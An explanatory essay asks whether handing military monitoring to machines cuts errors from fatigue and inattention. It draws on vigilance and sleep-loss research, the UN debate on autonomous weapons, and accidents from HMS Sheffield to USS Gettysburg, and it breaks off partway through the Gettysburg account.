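# Does handing air defence, electronic warfare and intelligence work to machines reduce military error from fatigue and inattention?

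## What is handed to machines, and why tiredness is the argument for it

Armed forces use machines for some of their monitoring, such as following objects on radar, sorting radio signals and searching surveillance video. Governments give several reasons for this, including speed, the volume of data and the safety of crews. Another reason is that people watching displays suffer from fatigue and inattention. Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lack of sleep, the time of day or long periods of work. Inattention is a failure to notice or follow something within sight or hearing, and it affects rested people too. Machines do not get tired or bored, but a force that relies on them does not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

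### A night watch at sea

In a warship's combat information centre, the crew combines reports from radar, sonar, radio and lookouts into one picture for the captain. *Division Officer Training*, an undated U.S. Navy information sheet for junior officers, sets out who stands watch there and what each person must report. The equipment it describes is older.

At three in the morning, the surface search radar operator has to notice each new ship and any change in its relative movement, and judge how close it will pass. The operator also reports low-flying aircraft, which the surface radar detects well, and any change in the radar's own performance. That last duty is easy to neglect because a radar that has lost sensitivity can show much the same screen as an empty sea. Other sailors follow aircraft and assign each one an identity. An object followed by a sensor system, together with its position,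 course and assigned identity, is called a track.

The electronic warfare operator works with a receiver instead of a radar and has to notice emissions from other people's radars. A supervisor combines bearings to locate a signal's source and tells the tactical action officer at once about any threatening emitter. The supervisor also checks that the ship does not transmit when ordered to stay silent. The tactical action officer, who usually has the authority to release weapons, has to notice how the reports fit together, for instance whether an unfamiliar radar signal comes from an unidentified aircraft on the same bearing.

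Part of a watch supervisor's job, in the U.S. Navy's words, is to rotate watchkeepers to "minimize boredom and fatigue". The Navy therefore already had a remedy for tired watchkeepers without automation, and a fair test of a machine should compare it with a crew on a sensible rota as well as with an exhausted one.

Two kinds of error matter in this work. A miss is a real threat or target that nobody reports, and a false alarm is a report of one that is not there. Misidentification can produce either. Labelling a hostile aircraft as friendly is a miss, and labelling an airliner as hostile is a false alarm.

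Sailors still do much of this work, according to the U.S. Navy's *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), the occupational standard for those who operate surveillance radars and identification equipment. Sailors at the lowest grade listed, E4, track and classify air contacts and resolve conflicts over identity. They also check IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a code. Chief petty officers, grade E7, manage the engagement of air targets with weapons. E4 sailors also configure the radar's automatic tracking, so they already share the watching with a machine and have to set it up correctly.

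### The three fields and the four functions

Air defence detects, identifies and engages aircraft, missiles and drones. Electronic warfare detects and identifies radio and radar emissions and jams them. Its specialists keep an "electronic order of battle", a list of the friendly and hostile signals they may meet in a given area. On a ship, according to the U.S. Navy, they may also jam or deceive enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Intelligence work screens images, video, sonar and signals for things that matter to a commander. It usually produces a report, which may lead to an attack.

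In each field a machine can take over four functions: sensing, analysing, deciding and acting.

| Field | Sensing | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Detecting an object and forming a track | Working out what it is from its course, speed and IFF reply | Ranking threats and choosing which to engage | Firing a missile or gun |
| Electronic warfare | Receiving an emission | Matching the signal to a known type of emitter | Choosing whether and how to jam | Transmitting the jamming signal or releasing chaff |
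| Intelligence work | Recording video, sound or signals | Marking objects or sounds of interest | Choosing what an analyst or commander will see | Sending the report or redirecting the sensor |

The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine completes before a person must step in. The U.S. Navy divides the work of the information centre differently, into gathering, processing, display, evaluation and dissemination. Its scheme does not include action, because evaluation ends in a recommendation to the commander.

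Tiredness is a better reason for delegating some of these functions than others. It applies most directly to sensing and the first steps of analysis, where the task is to keep looking and to respond the same way at hour six as at minute five. Even rested people get worse at this as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Tired officers also make poor decisions, but a machine that replaces them must be able to handle cases such as an airliner that fails to answer an IFF query because its equipment is faulty. Tiredness therefore justifies automatic detection but is not enough, without further evidence, to justify automatic fire.

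### Who can still intervene

Forces usually combine people and machines in one of three arrangements. In the first, the machine may find a track, identify it and recommend an engagement, but a person must approve each action. This gives the crew a chance to catch the machine's false alarms. It also means relying on a person who may be tired and approve too readily or too late.

In the second arrangement, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action. US forces have for many years operated the Aegis system at sea and the Patriot system on land this way to defend against missile attacks that leave little time to respond. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out to government experts on autonomous weapons that the control a "kill switch" provides depends on how long the operator has to use it. For example, if a system fires 20 seconds after it raises an alert, and the officer needs 15 seconds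 to read and understand the track, five seconds remain for the decision. The officer also has to monitor the machine, which is the kind of work the machine was meant to relieve.

In the third arrangement, no person takes part while the machine acts. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

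Governments and campaigners disagree about how much control people keep by setting parameters in advance. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation counted limits on target types, duration and area among the means of human control, and held that control need not be direct. Human Rights Watch replied to a similar idea that the value of such parameters depends on their quality, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack. Both positions bear on fatigue, because a rested planner can set careful limits at noon for a machine to apply unchanged at three in the morning, but cannot foresee what will be on the screen by then.

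Intelligence work can end up in the third arrangement without anyone choosing it. If software searches a thousand hours of video and passes ten to an analyst, nobody reviews the other 990. The analyst can correct the software's false alarms but won't see what it missed unless someone regularly samples the discarded video.

### Who makes the case

The Office of the Secretary of Defense made the clearest official statement of the argument from tiredness in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). It repeated the saying that unmanned aircraft suit "dull, dirty, or dangerous" missions, and said they suit the dull ones because of "the better sustained alertness of machines over that of humans".

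The Office of the Secretary of Defense used the example of the 1999 Kosovo conflict, in which B-2 bomber crews flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia over 34 days. Commanders added a third pilot to the usual two, but fatigue remained their main concern, and they put the limit at about 40 hours. The Office contrasted this with the unmanned Predator, which had flown day-long missions over Afghanistan and Iraq almost continuously for nearly two years. People flew the Predator too, but they did so from the United States, in four-hour duty periods. The comparison is good evidence for moving crews out of the aircraft so that fresh crews can relieve them, but weak evidence that machines stay alert, since the Predator's endurance depended on people working in shifts.

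Rotas also have drawbacks. The same document cites an assessment by RAND, a research organisation, that longer bomber missions might require four crews per aircraft instead of two. The Air Force would then have to fly many more training sorties or let each crew practise less. After a handover, the new crew can also have a poorer grasp of the situation for a while. The case for automation is stronger in a force that cannot find or train enough people than in one that has enough but schedules them badly.

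Russia has used this argument most persistently at the UN. Its 2021 paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, says that autonomous weapons can reduce harm related to "operator error, his/her mental or physiological state, ethical, religious or moral values". Russia repeated the list in nearly the same words in its 2025 submission. It does not name fatigue, but fatigue is clearly part of an operator's physiological state and can lead to errors such as missing a track. The list also includes the operator's values, which may prevent an error if, for example, she declines to fire because she believes the target is a family home. A machine removes the influence of both fatigue and values, but only the removal of fatigue counts in its favour without further argument.

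The Russian Federation (2026) has since returned to the theme in a position paper, which says military AI can "reduce the risk of human error". It cites a report by the UN Secretary-General, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025). That report includes the claim only as a summary of what several states had submitted, and Russia was one of the states that made submissions. The claim therefore rests on the opinions of governments, not on a measurement. The position paper also lists reliability and testing in real conditions among the ways to keep control of such systems, yet objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the international discussion.

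Other governments make a more modest claim, or a different one. Japan's submission, which the United Nations printed with the report, lists "reduction of human errors" among the possible benefits, along with saving labour, and insists that AI should support human decisions. The United States, in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), argued for automation without mentioning fatigue. It said that commanders may have to consider hours of surveillance video, and that software to pick out objects of interest would let analysts search more of it and spend their time on tasks that need judgement. It also argued that automatic defences against rockets and mortars give troops more time to consider a response. These arguments would hold even if no analyst ever tired. They need evidence instead that the software finds the right objects and that commanders use the time they gain.

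### The missing premise

Set out step by step, the argument from tiredness runs as follows.

1. People miss things when they are tired or distracted.
2. Machines do not tire or become distracted.
3. Therefore, handing the work to machines lowers error.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, although how much tiredness affects people varies a great deal with the task and the amount of sleep lost. But machines that do not tire can still fail in other ways, so the conclusion follows only if they add fewer errors than they remove. Advocates often leave this premise unstated.

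A simple sum makes the missing premise explicit:

*Net change = human errors removed − machine errors added − errors caused by the new division of work*

A positive result means fewer errors overall. Governments have acknowledged both terms that count against delegation. The concerns states raised with the United Nations included technical failure, design flaws, manipulated data and mistakes in selecting targets, which all belong in the second term. States also raised excessive trust in AI, automation bias (following a machine's advice without enough checking, or missing what it did not report) and the loss of time for decisions. These belong in the third term because they arise from how people and machines share the job. The United States, which supports the technology, accepted in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that forces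 must take practical steps to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements".

As an invented example, suppose a watch team makes 40 errors in a month, 12 of them through fatigue or inattention. A new system prevents 10 of those 12. But it makes 4 errors that the team would not have made, and the team, now relying on it, lets through 3 more that it would previously have caught. Errors fall by 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, from 40 to 37 a month. Suppose an enemy then starts using a signal that the system handles badly, and the system's errors rise from 4 to 8. The monthly total is now 41, one more than before the system was introduced, even though the operators are no more tired.

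In the example, tiredness and inattention account for 12 of the 40 errors, so a machine whose only advantage is staying alert can remove at most 12 of them. Anyone who promises a larger improvement has to show that the machine also judges more accurately than a rested person.

A single error total can also mislead, because some errors have worse consequences than others. A system that reports more faint contacts will usually miss fewer missiles and raise more false alarms. Some false alarms may lead a force to destroy an airliner or to attack its own or allied troops by mistake (friendly fire). Misses and false alarms therefore need separate counts, and a commander has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

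## How much error sleep loss and wandering attention cause

By not tiring or losing attention, a machine can prevent at most the errors that people make through fatigue and inattention. Psychologists have measured these errors in two separate lines of research. In one, they have rested people watch a dull display and count what they miss over time. In the other, they keep people awake or shorten their nights, and test them on many kinds of task. A rested operator whose attention is drifting needs a break from the screen, while a tired one needs sleep.

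### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as the flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. Noyes adds in a short history of the subject that radar operators worked eight-hour shifts at the time.

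Mackworth reduced the radar task to its essentials. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip, and there were 12 in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 steps. Some watched for one hour, others for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

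Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. At 18 skips per half hour, that is at most about two extra misses in each block. Even so few misses matter greatly if each one is an undetected submarine. A break after the first half hour restored performance completely.

Mackworth also tried two ways of rousing people in the middle of a watch. Some participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after the only call, which came an hour in and encouraged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert there and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect. The call both interrupted and encouraged participants, so the experiment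 cannot show which helped. The failed warning suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to keep a crew alert.

### Which tasks show the fall

Later researchers found the vigilance decrement in a wide range of tasks, and it usually comes early. According to the National Academies, the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. If that holds at sea, most of the loss would remain after cutting a watch from four hours to two, and only much shorter spells at the screen would avoid it.

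People miss more signals when the signals are weak or brief, or when they do not know where the next one will appear. They also do worse when harmless background events come quickly, even if real signals make up the same share of events. People generally do better at listening tasks than at watching tasks. These tasks resemble parts of an electronic warfare or radar operator's job, but the evidence on complicated displays is mixed. In one experiment, people monitored three displays at once and began missing signals almost immediately. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. If operators in a warship's information centre, which also has many sources, miss signals at a steady rate from the first minute, the cause is the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the watch.

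Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. For stationary signals, the decline in detection was rapid, small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving or changing signals, and he assumed that tired eyes caused the difference. None of the studies was really acceptable by his own criteria, and he used many of them because little else was available. Few had properly established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Many averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

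Teichner also complained that most volunteers had almost no practice, and at least two studies had found that practice considerably reduced misses. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate the errors of experienced operators. However, the wartime radar observers missed submarines despite extensive training.

### Failing to see and declining to report

An operator can miss a signal because she has become worse at telling it from the background. She can also see it as well as ever but want stronger evidence before she reports it. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits (signals correctly reported). If H is the proportion of real signals that the operator reports, and F is the proportion of harmless events that she reports by mistake, then:

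*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell signal from background. The criterion, c, is higher when the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose an operator begins a watch with 89 percent hits and 11 percent false alarms, a d′ of about 2.5. If she later has 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, her d′ is still about 2.5, so she sees as well as before and has only become more cautious. If her hits had fallen to 80 percent while her false alarms rose to 20 percent, her d′ would have dropped to about 1.7, and she would be seeing less well.

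*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a sixty-year dispute among researchers over whether people on a long watch grow more cautious about reporting a signal or less sensitive to it. Early reviewers mostly found growing caution. Raja Parasuraman concluded in the late 1970s that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the operator had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, for example by judging whether a tone was slightly louder than usual. Judi See and colleagues then pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. The average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large by the usual conventions, and the loss appeared in many more kinds of task than Parasuraman had identified.

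Thomson and colleagues later gave a reason to distrust such results. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms. As they grow more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that did not occur. To test this, Thomson's group asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures and included near misses, which were words for creatures without four legs. When they compared only the targets with the near misses, people still grew more cautious, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers have disputed both the argument and the method. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think loss of sensitivity should not be dismissed altogether.

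Recent work tends to attribute the vigilance decrement to changes in caution and to lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reported a change in criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a signal, in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, which has so far appeared only as a conference poster. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues found changes in caution, guessing and lapses, but not in sensitivity.

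The distinction matters for delegation because growing caution is partly rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best threshold:

*Optimum β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]*

β is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "signal" than under "no signal" before the operator should report. P(N) and P(S) are the chances that an event is noise or a signal. The other terms are the value of correctly staying silent, the cost of a false alarm, the value of a hit and the cost of a miss. If one event in 100 is a signal and the stakes are equal on both sides, β is 99, and the operator should report only when the evidence is overwhelming. If hits and misses matter 99 times as much as false alarms and correct silences, β falls to 1.

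Trainees usually practise on frequent signals, then go on watch and find that real ones are rare. An operator who becomes more reluctant to report contacts over the first half hour may be adjusting sensibly to that rarity, but she may also give too little weight to the harm a missed missile would do. If caution explains most of the misses, a machine with a fixed threshold will catch more threats than she does late in the watch, but it will also raise more false alarms. Her commander could get some of the same effect by telling her to report doubtful contacts. If lapses of attention explain most of the misses, instructions will not help much and the machine has a real advantage.

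Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. The traditional explanation was boredom, in which the task demands too little and the watcher's arousal falls. Grier and colleagues (2003) countered that people rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. The rival explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. But experiments that raised people's motivation or interest reduced both their mind wandering and the decline in their performance, which is hard to explain if the supply has simply run out. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline. A force can still use the remedies that work, but it should be wary of predictions about the size of the effect on a new display that rest on theory alone.

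### What lack of sleep does

Sleep researchers distinguish total deprivation, which means no sleep for at least one night, from restriction, which means short sleep over several nights. Restriction is more common in ordinary life. Many experiments on both use a test in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears. A response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse.

Sleep-dose experiments allow each group a fixed number of hours in bed every night. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known one in 2003. People restricted to four or six hours did progressively worse on the reaction test and a symbol-matching test, until they scored as badly as people who had gone without sleep altogether. They rated themselves sleepier at first, but their ratings then hardly changed, as Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) report in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due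 to sleep deprivation*. A supervisor who asks people on the night watch whether they feel fit for duty will therefore get an unreliable answer. Recovering from a run of short nights takes several good nights, whereas one can be enough after total deprivation.

Effects on judgement are harder to measure. *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows*, a UT News article, describes a study in which Todd Maddox and David Schnyer of the University of Texas tested 49 West Point cadets twice, 24 hours apart. The cadets had to sort items into categories by overall impression rather than by a rule they could state. The 28 who slept between sessions improved from 74 to 78.3 percent correct, while the 21 who stayed awake fell from 73.1 to 70.7 percent. One night without sleep therefore made a difference of about 6.7 percentage points, most of it improvement that the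 tired cadets failed to make. The loss was much larger among cadets who switched to deliberate rules. Maddox linked the result to telling an enemy soldier from a civilian, but the experiment did not test that directly.

Longer sleep deprivation in more realistic settings produces a clearer breakdown in performance. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) describes a simulated military operation in which teams of soldiers worked continuously for up to 80 hours. At about 36 hours, the soldiers began to lose track of critical tasks, stop updating their maps with incoming information and put off jobs they had previously done at once. Keeping an accurate picture of the situation is also the main job of a warship's information centre.

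Some abilities hold up surprisingly well without sleep. In a 1964 experiment, naval personnel played two simulated battle games after 30 to 60 hours awake. In one, they tracked and intercepted targets as well as ever. The other required them to plan ahead and weigh the pros and cons of each move, and 30 hours without sleep impaired them substantially. Performance on intelligence tests, logical reasoning and tasks with well-practised rules also holds up after 36 hours or more awake, apparently because people find the tasks interesting enough to make an extra effort. Sleep loss is more likely to impair performance on the same tasks once repetition has made them dull.

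Tired people have particular difficulty changing their minds. At Washington State University, 13 volunteers stayed awake for 62 hours while 13 others slept normally. All learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to and which to ignore, then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. The rested volunteers caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, but the sleepless ones had almost no success even after 40, according to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* (Honn, Morris and colleagues, 2023) reports a second task, apparently with the same volunteers, in which an arrow sometimes reversed direction just after it appeared. The computer adjusted the timing so that rested people failed on about half of the hard reversals and 4 percent of the easy ones. Lack of sleep raised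 the error rate on the easy reversals but did not change it on the hard ones.

Twenty-six healthy young adults are a small sample, and few crews stay awake for 62 hours. But the pattern agrees with Harrison and Horne's review, in which sleep-deprived people kept following plans that had stopped working. In one business game, players who had been awake for 36 hours went bankrupt or nearly so because they repeated decisions that had worked earlier, although they could still understand complex written material.

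Of the four functions of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting, these results suggest no single obvious candidate for automation, because sleep loss does most harm to both dull sensing and decisions in unexpected situations. Rule-bound analysis, such as checking a track against a list of identification criteria, suffers least while it still holds the operator's interest. It is also among the easiest parts of the work to write into software, so a force could automate it first and gain little protection from fatigue.

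### Tired people in real jobs

Studies of people at work suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Kayser and colleagues cite a study in which junior hospital doctors had more lapses of attention after night shifts. Those who worked about 85 hours a week had twice as many lapses as those who worked about 65. Tired pilots have also been slower to respond and less vigilant. But anaesthetists who had been on call all night monitored a simulated patient's vital signs without difficulty, though they did worse on a reasoning test. Many hospital studies compare tired doctors with doctors on a day off who are still recovering from earlier shifts, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

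Military cases are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of cause. During the 1991 Gulf War, American troops who had slept very little for 48 hours lost track of positions, then fired on and destroyed vehicles from their own unit. Researchers noticed a similarity to the 80-hour exercise, in which maps were neglected. The comparison is plausible, but a single incident cannot show how often equally tired units avoided such mistakes.

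In 2017 two US destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found tired crews on both ships, along with serious faults in training and seamanship. The collisions are good evidence that a navy can let exhausted people stand watch, but not of how much of the error sleep would have prevented.

### Rest as the competing remedy

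Mackworth's remedies were shorter spells at the screen, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Such interruptions would leave a screen unwatched for roughly a tenth of the time unless someone else covered it. Alternating half-hour watches would require two people per screen, although the person off watch could do other work in the same room if changing tasks refreshed attention as well as rest does.

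Giving operators feedback requires fewer people, but it is difficult on a real watch because nobody knows at the time what the operator has missed. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that regular feedback reduced the decline in performance on a task requiring fine visual discriminations. A supervisor can insert artificial targets and score the responses, but Gawron warns that false signals are like crying wolf and that irrelevant signals can greatly delay the response to real ones. Adding a second watcher does not fully solve the problem either, because two people can lose vigilance together.

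Sources differ on whether operators should train on rare or frequent signals. Gawron reports that practice with rare signals reduces the later decline in new operators' performance, while the National Academies report that people trained on frequent signals go on to detect more of them. Both can be true, because the first finding concerns how far performance falls and the second concerns its overall level. Better displays avoid the need to choose between the two. Stronger signals, signals that stay visible for up to about four seconds, and alerts that combine sound with vision all improve detection without requiring the machine to decide what a contact is.

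Breaks do not make up for lost sleep, so crews also need enough sleep at regular hours, because alertness depends on the body's daily clock as well as the time since waking. A circadian watch schedule keeps each person's watch and sleep at the same hours every day. With three teams, a schedule of four hours on and eight off does this because it repeats every 12 hours. Five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours, so each team's sleeping time shifts from day to day. Both schedules average eight hours of watch a day, so switching to the four-hour schedule requires no extra sailors. Crews will still lose sleep if drills and maintenance fill the hours set aside for it.

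In some cases rest prevents as many errors as a machine would. Suppose an operator detects 90 percent of contacts when fresh and 80 percent after half an hour. A machine that always detects 90 percent would recover the lost 10 percentage points, but so would relieving the operator every half hour. Either way, 10 percent of contacts would still go undetected.

### From a lapse to a wrong shot

In a laboratory, a half-second lapse is an error by definition. For a radar operator, the same lapse may not matter, because a ship can stay in view for an hour and they will get many more chances to notice it. A lapse matters more when the target is a fast, low missile or a radar that transmits only briefly.

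Other people can also catch a lapse before it does harm. In an invented example, an operator overlooks 10 percent of new contacts, colleagues miss 20 percent of those omissions, and half of the rest come to light before they do harm. The harmful error rate is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 1 percent. Now suppose the whole team is short of sleep, so the operator overlooks 20 percent of contacts and colleagues miss half of the omissions. The rate becomes 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 5 percent. The operator's errors have doubled, but the team's harmful errors have risen fivefold. A test of volunteers working alone cannot reveal this effect, and it can also overstate the danger when one tired person works among rested colleagues.

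As a watch goes on, people usually report fewer things of every kind, including things that are not there. Inattention in rested operators therefore explains unreported missiles better than it explains an attack on an airliner. Fatigue is more likely to lead to a wrong shot by keeping someone from revising a belief, as when an officer has labelled a track hostile and does not take in new evidence that it is friendly. The sleepless volunteers at Washington State made this kind of error in a task with numbers on a screen and imaginary money. Finding out how often tired crews make it with weapons would require records of real watches matched with records of the crews' sleep.

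## Which past accidents a tireless watcher would have prevented

Few records match watches with the crew's sleep, so the best substitute is the official inquiry after an accident. An inquiry can establish whether anyone was tired or inattentive, and whether the equipment held the right data. It is harder to tell whether an automatic system would have acted correctly, because that depends on the rules its designers would have chosen, and anyone who knows how an accident ended can think of a rule that would have prevented it.

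### Missed attacks

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 of her crew. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Another ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the attacking aircraft and broadcast a warning, but the officer left in charge of Sheffield's operations room did not react. When the anti-air warfare officer returned, he did not believe the aircraft could reach them. Nobody called the crew to action stations or fired chaff, metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar.

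The board described some of the crew as bored by inactivity, which points to inattention more than fatigue. An automatic launcher that fired chaff on receiving Glasgow's warning might well have saved Sheffield. Sheffield's own warning receiver would not have helped, because the ship's satellite transmission was drowning out other signals. The launcher would also have fired chaff in response to Glasgow's earlier false alarms. That would have mattered little, since chaff harms nobody, but automatically firing missiles on the same evidence would have been dangerous.

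Five years later, on 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocets at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had known about the aircraft for well over half an hour. Iraqi jets often flew through the area to attack tankers, and the tactical action officer expected this one to pass by. The watch team did not notice the jet turn towards the ship, and a lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed poor watchkeeping and the low readiness of the ship's weapons.

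The Stark already had a machine that could detect radar signals without tiring, its radar warning receiver. But according to published accounts of the attack, the operator had switched off its audible alarm because harmless signals set it off so often that it distracted him. The crew had also left the Phalanx, an automatic gun for destroying incoming missiles, in standby. In automatic mode it might have fired, but the ship would probably have had to turn first, because the gun was at the stern and the missiles came from near the bow.

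On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. US officials first told reporters that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone that was returning at the same time. If they did, better identification might have saved the soldiers. Officials describing an early military review later said the drone had probably flown too low for the radar to detect, and that the outpost had no weapon able to shoot it down. In that case, even an alert operator could not have seen it on the radar screen.

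On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar and other defences did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. They did not assign blame or recommend discipline, as ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reported. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

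A tireless watcher would therefore have had the best chance of helping on the Sheffield and the Stark, where somebody had useful information and did not act on it. At Port Shuaiba, the force needed a sensor that could detect the drone. Automatic systems can also miss attacks because of faults. In 1991, a timing error made a Patriot battery's radar search for an Iraqi missile in the wrong part of the sky.

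### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar tracking with weapons control, recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification (IFF) code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

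Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the error. One operator had also left his IFF query pointed at the airliner's departure airport, and he probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. It was mid-morning and the crew were at battle stations, so fatigue is not a likely explanation. They were paying close attention to an attack that they expected but that was not happening.

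Aegis displayed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Simple automation, such as an arrow showing the trend, could have helped because it would have shown that the reports of a descent were wrong.

Automatic fire is harder to assess. The aircraft had left an airport that the Iranian military also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. A program that treated those facts as enough to fire would have destroyed the airliner even without stress or distortion. If the program had instead held fire because the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, it would have spared the airliner, but it would also have spared a fighter whose pilot imitated one.

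If Iran's account is correct, wrong radar bearings misled the Iranian air defence unit that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. The unit fired two missiles at the airliner shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, and all 176 people on board died. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar with north. The bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The investigators also reported that the operator could not get a message through to his command centre and fired without permission.

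Canadian citizens and residents were among the dead, and Canada's government set up a forensic team that found this explanation incomplete and poorly supported. The team placed more blame on senior Iranian officials, who had kept the airspace open while their air defences were on high alert. If the Iranian account is right, a machine that used the same radar would have had the same error in its data. It would have needed an independent check, such as comparing the track with the airliner's civilian transponder signal or with the list of departures.

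Both crews were also readier than usual to fire. The Vincennes was operating a year after the attack on the Stark, and the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship. Flight 752 took off a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, when Iranian air defence crews expected retaliation. Both forces had lowered what signal detection theory calls the criterion, the amount of evidence they needed to call something a threat. Commanders might lower a machine's threshold for the same reasons, even though the machine itself does not become nervous after an attack.

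### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. The ship was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later.

The first jet was an F/A-18 Super Hornet, equipped as a refuelling tanker and returning to the carrier. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser Gettysburg and assumed it was chasing a Houthi drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The cruiser fired on a second jet 92 seconds after the first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). That pilot accelerated away, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind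 the jet. The cruiser was about to attack a third jet when someone on board shouted "abort".

#### Why the jets looked like missiles

The Gettysburg's crew had little practice working with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a fuel ship. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's air strikes, and members of her watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return.

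The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to object, according to Marine Corps Times. Later that night, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

Several pieces of equipment that might have corrected this belief were faulty or restricted:

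- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening.
- The IFF system had intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old replies, or failed to match a reply to the radar picture that the ships shared.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
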